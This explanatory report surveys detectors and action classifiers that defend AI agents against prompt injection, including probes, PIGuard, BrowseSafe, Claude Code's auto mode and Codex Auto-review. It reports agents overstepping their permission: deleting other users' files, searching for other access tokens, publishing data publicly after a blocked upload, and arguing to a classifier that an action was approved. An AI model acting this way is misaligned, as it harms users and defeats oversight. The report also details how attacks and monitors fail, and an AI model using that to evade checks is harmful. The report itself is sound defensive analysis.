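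The examples came from AgentDojo runs in 92 combinations of task area, system prompt and attack template. The researchers trained each probe on eight combinations. The strictest test used 16 others, with task areas, system prompts and templates that were all new to the probe. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test to pick the best layer in each model.

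The probe adds almost no delay, since it needs only one multiplication per activation. It requires access to the activations, which companies renting a closed model normally lack. As a possible workaround, Dong and colleagues ran transcripts from other agents through Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and applied its probe. This worked about as well as each agent's own probe, but a company would have to pay to run the second model.

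The agents often obeyed injections that the probe could detect from their activations. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps at which the probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B's input. In 30.9% of them, the model's written reasoning did not mention the risk. In another 47.0%, the reasoning identified the risk, but the model did not respond safely.

A probe can trigger a response the model would not have produced on its own. When the probe's score passed 0.5, the researchers' software inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. Inserting the warning at every step was equally secure but reduced task completion to 82.4%, so the probe's main benefit here was avoiding warnings on harmless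 steps.

Dong and colleagues also had another model rewrite injections until they hijacked the agent. The probes still scored at least 0.99 on these. But the rewriting targeted only the agent, so this is weak evidence of how the probes would perform against an attacker who also tries to evade them.

### Choosing a threshold

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a product must use just one. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

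Attacks are rare, so most alarms will be false at any practical threshold, but the number of false alarms varies greatly. Suppose a company's agents read 200,000 tool results a day, 40 of which contain planted instructions, and each task involves 20 results. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes that false alarms occur independently.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Harmless results flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
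|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 of 40 | 5% | about 10,000 | 0.4% | 64% |
| Middle | 32 of 40 | 1% | about 2,000 | 1.6% | 18% |
| High | 20 of 40 | 0.1% | about 200 | 9% | 2% |

At the middle threshold, only about one alarm in 64 is real. Even at the high threshold, which misses half the attacks, ten out of eleven alarms are false. The right setting depends on what an alarm does. If it ends the task, even a 1% false positive rate could be intolerable. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector at 1%, but suggest that a product that handles interruptions efficiently could accept 5% or even 10%.

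A detector can miss nearly all attacks when its threshold is raised to reduce false alarms. In Liu's tests on AgentDojo, PIGuard at its default threshold caught 73.1% of injected tool results and flagged 20.0% of harmless ones. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of injected ones. PIGuard missed this many despite a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.83, so the activation probes' higher AUROC scores cannot be converted into a miss rate either.

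### Testing detectors on what agents actually read

Developers often choose detectors by their scores on public benchmarks, many of which consist of ordinary prose, but agents mostly read tool results, such as database records, lists and one-line confirmations. Liu tested whether the benchmark scores held for tool results, using 15 detectors released between 2023 and 2026 and the two judges described above.

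Liu needed tool results that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded 339 harmless results from 97 tasks. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated mailboxes, calendars and bank records, ran the same calls again, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt to label results by searching for the attack text had failed because AgentDojo reformats long text, which made the search miss every copy of one attack.

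Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. This time Liu put the attacks in product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write. The third test set was BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and coding answers with planted instructions. Mozilla.ai had concluded in 2025, after testing on BIPIA's emails and tables, that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection.

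The table gives results for eight of the detectors. The two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. The other three show the share of injections caught when the threshold allowed a 1% false alarm rate on that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
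| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

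PIGuard was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA but one of the worst on AgentDojo, where it let through almost 98% of injected results. The detectors' rankings on these two benchmarks were essentially unrelated. Rankings on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, were only weakly related. Prismor, for example, scored well on AgentDojo but much worse on τ-bench.

False alarms were more consistent. Detectors that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too, but their behaviour on ordinary prose did not predict this. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of harmless τ-bench results. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change. If the software drops flagged results, a false alarm like this can end a legitimate task.

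### What the detectors had seen in training

Liu traced PIGuard's high BIPIA score to its published training data, which contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none of the attacks in the test half. It also included 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. Liu used only test-half attacks for the main results. Including the training-half attacks in the evaluation would have raised PIGuard's score only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

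So PIGuard had learned to find attacks of that style in documents of that kind, rather than simply memorising the attacks. The τ-bench results support this explanation. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on the attack text did not help when the surrounding material was new.

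Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool results containing planted instructions. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found no attack from any of the benchmarks. The search could find only exact copies, and only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had enough public training data to check.

Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs. The evidence for this is strong in PIGuard's case, but resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Prompt Guard 2's documentation doesn't mention training on agent data, yet both versions caught more than half of the injections on each agent benchmark and raised almost no false alarms.

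Knowing the user's request did not reliably improve detection. At a 1% false alarm rate, the judges, which saw the request, caught 55% to 57% of injections on AgentDojo and 54% to 78% on τ-bench, fewer than the best small classifiers. When Liu gave the request to Sheltron, a small classifier that can accept it, its catch rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's makers don't document this use, so it may not have been trained for it.

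Formatting made a surprisingly large difference to false alarms. Removing field names from AgentDojo results, which a developer could easily do, cut PIGuard's false alarm rate at the default threshold from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed the share of attacks caught. At a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks, even without the field names.

Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and chose each threshold on the same harmless results used for scoring. Both choices favour the detectors, which would probably miss a larger share of a real attacker's attempts. Liu also left out commercial services such as Prompt Shields, so their performance on the same material is unknown.

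### Web pages are harder

Web pages are longer and messier than the tool results in Liu's study. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 14,719 pages based on anonymised content from real websites. Some attacks are in parts of the page that human visitors can't see, and others are written into the visible text. Harmless pages also contain hidden fields, comments and other features like those attackers use to hide instructions, so a detector can't succeed by treating every hidden element as an attack.

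Prompt Guard 2 caught only 21% to 22% of the attacks on these pages, while GPT-5 caught 79% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, BrowseSafe, on the benchmark's training pages, and it caught 84.1% in under a second. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, which keeps it fast. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has released the model publicly.

BrowseSafe had an advantage over the other models because its training and test pages came from the same generator. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the others would match or beat it after the same fine-tuning. They also tested the method on new material, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The usual score of 0.905 rose to 0.935 on websites absent from the training data, but fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and 0.788 when the attacks were in parts of the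 page not used in training. As with PIGuard, the setting of an attack mattered at least as much as its content.

On the test pages, 97.8% of BrowseSafe's alarms were for real attacks. That share would be lower on the open web, because a browser agent encounters far fewer attacks there. The published rates imply that about half the test pages contained one.

On average, the models were better at detecting attacks in invisible parts of the page than attacks blended into visible text. They also did worse as the wording became less obvious. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious pages and the share of harmless pages classified correctly, was 84.9% for explicit commands and 74.6% for instructions disguised as ordinary content, which attackers will probably prefer.

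BrowseSafe reduces the delay by checking a page while the agent plans its next step. It divides a long page into pieces, checks them in parallel, and flags the whole page if any piece looks malicious. This avoids missing an attack at the end of a page, but every extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues recommend sending borderline cases to a slower, more capable model.

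### Simple filters and weak benchmarks

A detector can also edit what the agent reads instead of only flagging it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter called the Sanitizer, a language model that receives the user's task and a tool result and rewrites the result without any suspected injection. The agent sees only the rewritten version. The Sanitizer needs no training, and the researchers used the same prompt on every benchmark.

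With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 57.7% to 0% on AgentDojo, and from 56.1% to 0% on τ-bench with added data-theft attacks. By comparison, AgentDojo's built-in detector lowered the rate to 7.95% on AgentDojo and halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On τ-bench, that detector stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 51.7%.

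The Sanitizer also reduced task completion on AgentDojo without attacks, from 83.0% to 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that repeatedly failed and attributed only two of the failures to the Sanitizer removing necessary information. Because the Sanitizer rewrites every result, the defended system generated 2.67 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

The researchers took the perfect scores mainly as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. Many of the attacks use fixed formats that a capable model recognises immediately. Yet PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 missed almost all easy attacks of this kind in Liu's AgentDojo test at a 1% false alarm rate.

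Some benchmarks also measured the wrong thing. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the set available to the agent and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill, so the agent could not complete the task even if it ignored the attack.

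The researchers tested the Sanitizer against a stronger attacker by attacking AgentDojo's messaging tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the previous one had failed. The standard attacks never succeeded. Injections disguised as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that had information about the defence and revised its attacks up to ten times succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. The staged attack succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model, which had a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo.

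## Detectors that inspect what the agent is about to do

An action classifier checks tool calls just before they run, so it can stop a theft that the input probe and the model's training both failed to prevent. In the inbox case, it would only have to detect that a user who asked for a summary had not asked the agent to forward confidential mail to a stranger, even if it missed the planted instruction.

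The fullest public account of an action classifier concerns auto mode, a setting in Claude Code that Anthropic introduced in March 2026. Until then, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that many had stopped paying close attention. Its later study of 1,053 paid testers supported this concern. Other users had switched the requests off. In auto mode, a second language model decides in the user's place. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

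### Which actions reach the classifier

Many tool calls never reach the classifier, because checking each one with a language model would add cost and delay. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules the user or their company has set, which can allow an action, block it or require a person's approval. If no rule covers the action, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working directory, apart from some protected ones. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

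Auto mode suspends user-written rules that are broad enough to allow any shell command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Narrower rules, such as permission to run a particular test, stay in force. A company that wants more protection can send almost every shell command to the classifier, which adds delay.

Anthropic exempts edits to project files because developers can review them afterwards in version control, which records each change. This is sensible for ordinary source code, which usually does nothing until somebody runs it, but less so where a project's files control live systems. An independent test described below found many unauthorised changes among the exempt edits.

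When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry rather than ending the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. If the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

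### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The current version does not receive simple lookups, such as file reads, but does receive the project's file of standing instructions. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier does not receive the results of the tool calls or anything the agent wrote to explain its actions.

Planted instructions enter through tool results, so withholding those results from the classifier keeps an attacker's text away from it. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and a coding agent tries to follow it. The classifier receives the proposed web request but not the file. It can still block the request, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

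Anthropic removes the agent's prose for a different reason. The agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, and the classifier might accept the argument. When Anthropic tested a classifier that received both the prose and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions, possibly because the longer transcript gave the agent more room to present its actions favourably. A classifier that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

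Withholding tool results also deprives the classifier of evidence it sometimes needs. If the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a proper search or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for protection against injection, and has since restored a little context that its own software collects. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

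An agent can hand part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent, which receives the first agent's instructions as if they were the user's. Everything the subagent does could then look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It also checks the subagent's actions as they happen and reviews its work at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still gets the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

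### Rules for credentials and data

The classifier's instructions have a fixed part, which explains how to interpret actions and the user's wishes, and an editable part, where customers can change lists of rules written in ordinary English. Under the fixed part, the classifier must judge a command by what it would do, whatever it looks like, and must treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

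The credential rules depend on whether the agent had permission to use a credential for its current task. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens. Auto mode blocks this kind of search because the tokens might belong to a different job. By default, an agent may read the project's settings file and send a credential to the service it was issued for. It may not print a live credential into the conversation or a file, or use credentials that belong to the computer it is running on, unless the company has set it up to do so.

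The rules on data distinguish trusted destinations from external ones. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the repositories already linked to it. A repository that the agent links during the session remains external, as does any domain, storage area or company service that the customer has not listed as trusted. In one internal incident, an upload to a company drive failed, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

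Whether an action leaks data can depend on the destination. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement says that auto mode now checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted repository. A private repository can be an acceptable place for confidential code, but being private never makes it acceptable for passwords or personal data. The check depends on the information available to the classifier. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier treats a repository as private unless the address, or something else it can read, suggests otherwise.

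Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach, can enforce some of these decisions. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default. The agent lists the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews the list together with the command, and the sandbox opens the approved hosts for that command alone.

The guide divides block rules into two kinds. An exception can override the "soft" kind, and so can the user if the request is specific. Permission to force-push, which overwrites a repository's history, does not count unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action, but a prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it. The classifier can still miss a prohibition if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

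Neither the user nor an exception can override a "hard" rule. Auto mode has one such rule by default, which blocks data exfiltration. A user who wants to send such data must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule helps against injection because nothing that looks like consent should unlock the action. But a language model still has to recognise the action as exfiltration, so it may still miss some cases.

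Companies that need a firmer barrier can write rules that match particular tools or commands. The software applies these rules before it runs the classifier, and nothing the user says can override them. The software also ignores auto mode rules in the project's own settings files, so a downloaded project can't add exceptions.

### A quick decision and a slower one

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. The second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first because only the final instruction has changed.

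Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

| Test set | Rate measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

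The second stage makes the miss rate worse because it receives only the actions that the first stage has flagged. It can release one of these, but it can't catch anything that the first stage let through. If m is the first stage's miss rate and r is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases, then:

miss rate of both stages = m + (1 − m) × r

In the exfiltration test, the first stage flagged 982 attempts and missed 18. The two stages together missed 57, so the second stage must have released 39 that the first had correctly flagged, which makes r about 4%. For the overeager actions, r was about 11%. The second stage released harmless calls much more often, clearing about 810 of the roughly 850 that the first stage had flagged, or 95%.

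Accepting these extra misses keeps the product usable. With the first stage alone, an agent making harmless calls would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checks on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Users interrupted every few minutes might well switch the protection off, as some had done with the old approval requests.

The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's own staff, and companies with different systems may have more false alarms, particularly before they list their trusted services. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. That figure is compatible with the 0.4% because it counts correct blocks as well as false alarms, and a session can contain many calls.

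### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 overeager actions, too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the agent's request or a later review had found a problem. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that the agent attempted during real work and that somebody noticed.

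In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared systems, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It found something that resembled approval and did not check whether that approval covered the full consequences. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the repository's history. Approval of one action also does not extend to every similar action later in the session.

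This probably helps explain why reasoning leads to more misses. The second stage is meant to find legitimate reasons to release a flagged action, and a vague remark from the user can look like one. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

In many data thefts, it should be easier to judge whether the user consented. Someone who asks for a summary of the day's mail has said nothing that resembles permission to forward it. The judgement is harder when the user's task involves sending files or using credentials, because the attacker's action may differ from the authorised one only in its destination or contents. The miss rate on synthetic exfiltration is lower, at 5.7%, which fits this explanation, although the two test sets also differ in other ways.

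The 5.7% is also more relevant to prompt injection, since the overeager actions involved no attacker. Many of the synthetic attempts were disguised, so the test was not trivial. But Anthropic generated them for the test, and they did not come from attackers who had studied the classifier's decisions and adapted to them.

### Hardening the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, using three datasets that covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommended improvements. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it the newer rules on handling data and more context, such as whether a repository was public and what unsaved work it contained.

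Apollo repeated the test on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across these and the shared attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on unseen attacks is more informative, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the shared ones. Anthropic does not give a separate miss rate for unseen attacks, but if the classifier had originally missed 12 of 100, it would now catch six of those and miss about two of the 88 it used to catch, for a miss rate of roughly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks. The published results cover only attacks, so it is unclear how many false alarms the change added.

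The meaningful comparison is the fall from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. For the same reason, the 7% doesn't show that the classifier got worse after March, when it missed 5.7% of a different set.

### When the user does not state the limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that made the user's aim clear but not its limits. The researchers wrote 128 requests to cancel old computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove old code branches. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. The simulated systems also contained similar items the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another person's jobs. For each request, the researchers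 had a fixed list of the items the agent was authorised to change.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model compared each one with the list and classified 142 as unauthorised. A human checker agreed with its classification of 44 of the 50 actions sampled. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Allowed anyway | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
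|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

Exempt file edits accounted for 44% of the misses, and 49 of these 51 misses occurred when the agent was deleting stored files. The simulation kept its records in the project folder, and the agent often edited them directly when an expected command was unavailable. The exact share therefore depends on how the researchers built their test, but the problem is general because a classifier can't stop actions it never checks.

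Even if the classifier had checked and blocked all 51 edits, auto mode would still have allowed 64 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 45%. The classifier was stricter, but not much more accurate, on systems where mistakes would do more damage. Its overall miss rate on those systems was 74.7%, compared with 88.1% elsewhere, but its false alarm rate was 34.8%, compared with 9.2%.

Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. They also left out prompt injection and exfiltration.

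Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks to find out why the misses occurred. They tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and Qwen Code, from Alibaba's Qwen team. All three use a language model to approve or block actions. As the agents worked, these classifiers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. The agents proposed different actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the classifiers.

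Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that were not stated in the user's request or any earlier tool result. In a typical case, the user had asked the agent to delete old files but had not told it to delete only the user's own. Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to each request and reran the classifiers on the same actions.

| Product | Miss rate, original request → limits stated | False alarm rate, original request → limits stated |
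|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved, so the high miss rates on these tasks seem to come mostly from missing information. Auto mode is still partly at fault. Under its own instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised, so the classifier should have blocked many of these actions until the user had said more.

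Stating the limits helped the agents as well. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits in the request, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. The researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, but real users would leave some out.

Stronger models did not make the classifiers better at recognising unauthorised actions. Codex's classifier missed 77 of 84 with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Qwen Code's missed 25 of 35 with its usual model and 26 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one of 24 with Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

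Stating clear limits did not guarantee a block either. Codex's classifier rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. With the limits stated, it rated 30 unauthorised actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

### The cost of withholding tool results

The same study helps to measure what auto mode loses by keeping tool results from its classifier. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a common checking procedure based on Qwen Code's. Without clear limits, adding tool results did not lower the miss rate, which went from 58% to 62%. With the limits stated, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The drop was largest, from 60% to 4%, for jobs that the agent cancelled by number, because only an earlier tool result could show whose job it was.

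Codex already gives its classifier shortened tool results and lets it look up further information. This should help the classifier identify what an action would affect, but it also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. Yang and colleagues did not plant hostile text in the classifiers' input, so they measured the benefit of tool results but not the risk. An email agent might need a different balance between the two than a coding agent, since nearly everything it reads comes from outsiders.

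Their results also bear on an objection that Willison (2026) raised in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day auto mode launched. He was unconvinced by AI-based protection against injection because its decisions are not deterministic, and he had more trust in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. When Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Part of the protection on these ambiguous requests therefore depended on chance.

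Neither study shows how well an action classifier stops a hijacked agent. Yang and colleagues ran 244 cases with planted instructions on each product, but every unauthorised action they recorded came from a harmless request. The cases with planted instructions gave only false alarm rates, which were about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code.

### Google's critic and Meta's auditor

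Google and Meta have built related detectors that differ from auto mode mainly in their inputs. Google's User Alignment Critic is part of Chrome's browsing agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes it as a separate Gemini model that checks whether each action planned by the main model serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly.

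When the critic rejects an action, it returns feedback, and the main model makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user. A variant of the critic checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may open it. Since a web address can carry private data, Chrome adds a fixed check that restricts any address the model writes to known, public ones.

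Google's critic and auto mode's classifier are both based on the idea that a checker is safer if it never reads the attacker's text. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler. This is plausible when the agent is about to buy something on an unrelated site, since the metadata should be enough to reveal the problem. The argument is weaker when the agent is about to send the right person a message with the wrong contents, unless the metadata describes those contents in some detail. Parker's post gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for the critic.

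Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation describes a language model that receives a few worked examples and then audits the agent's reasoning and full record of actions for departures from the user's goal. AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of defences that also includes Prompt Guard 2. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, it can halt the agent as soon as it detects a change of goal, possibly before the agent has proposed any harmful tool call.

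| Detector | Reads outside content | Reads the agent's reasoning | After a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | No | No | The agent looks for a safer way |
| User Alignment Critic | No, only metadata about the action | No | The main model makes a new plan |
| AlignmentCheck | Yes, in the record of the run | Yes | The agent stops |

With the full record, AlignmentCheck can connect a strange action to the text that prompted it and detect gradual drift that no single tool call would reveal. But it has to read the attacker's words and any justification the agent has written, both of which Anthropic removes. It works less well on models whose reasoning doesn't mention injections, such as the one Peng and colleagues trained.

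*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) called its auditor, AlignmentCheck, "still experimental", although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production. AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks on a private Meta dataset, with a 2.5% false alarm rate, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but that result does not isolate AlignmentCheck's contribution.

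Meta's 17% miss rate is not directly comparable to auto mode's 17%, because Meta tested attacks, whereas Anthropic tested overeager actions by the agent itself. The false alarm rates are not directly comparable either. The companies used different data, and a false alarm from AlignmentCheck stops the agent, whereas one from auto mode usually makes it retry once.

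## How the layers are joined in working products

A detector only flags suspicious content or actions, and the software around the agent determines what happens next. The software might pass a flagged email to the agent with a warning, or withhold it entirely. If the detector flags an action, the software might require the agent to try again or end its work.

### From verdict to response

The mildest response is a warning. When Claude Code's input probe flags a tool result, the software still passes the result to the agent but adds a note to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. Chrome's response is stricter. Its input probe checks each page while the main model plans the next step, and according to Parker, the browser then blocks actions based on flagged content.

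When Claude Code blocks a tool call, it now usually gives the agent only the name of the rule that applied, such as data exfiltration. Codex's action classifier, Auto-review, returns a written rationale. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, each denial also comes with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent can continue with a materially safer alternative, or stop and ask the user.

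*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Auto-review examined 720 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. With manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 questions instead of three.

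Retries also give a hijacked agent another chance, so both products limit them. Both set one limit at three denials in a row, after which Codex interrupts the agent's turn. The second limit is ten denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn for Codex, and 20 blocks in a session for Claude Code.

These limits differ most when blocks are spread out. If the classifier blocked every fourth action it checked, Codex would stop at the 40th check and Claude Code at the 80th. If it blocked every tenth, Claude Code would stop at the 200th check, but Codex would never stop, because no 50 consecutive checks would contain more than five blocks. Claude Code's limit therefore catches an agent that oversteps occasionally but repeatedly, though it will also interrupt some long, innocent sessions.

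A hand-over works only if someone is there to take over. When auto mode was new, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This lets an overnight job continue after false alarms, but it also means there is no limit on how many attempts a hijacked agent can make.

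Users can overrule a block in both products. In Codex, a user's approval covers one retry of the exact action. Auto-review also reviews the retry, taking the approval into account, but it can deny the action again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Other products ask the user before certain actions even if no detector has found a problem. OpenAI designed the agent in Atlas to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, shows a preview before it sends a message or schedules a meeting. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork calls this approval system the product's primary safety mechanism. A user can choose "Don't ask again" for a type of action, and Cowork then stops asking about it for the rest of the conversation. If a user has chosen this for emails and an injection later in that conversation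 makes the agent send one, the user gets no preview.

Approval prompts become less useful when they are frequent. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. Still, both results support asking fewer, more substantial questions.

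### The inbox, layer by layer

Suppose the inbox agent has layered defences like Claude Code's and also requires confirmation before sending any email. The user again asks for a summary of ten messages, one of which contains the planted request.

The input probe scans the ten messages first. It may not have access to the user's request, so it has to check for planted instructions using only the text of the messages. It can add a warning, but the agent receives the messages either way.

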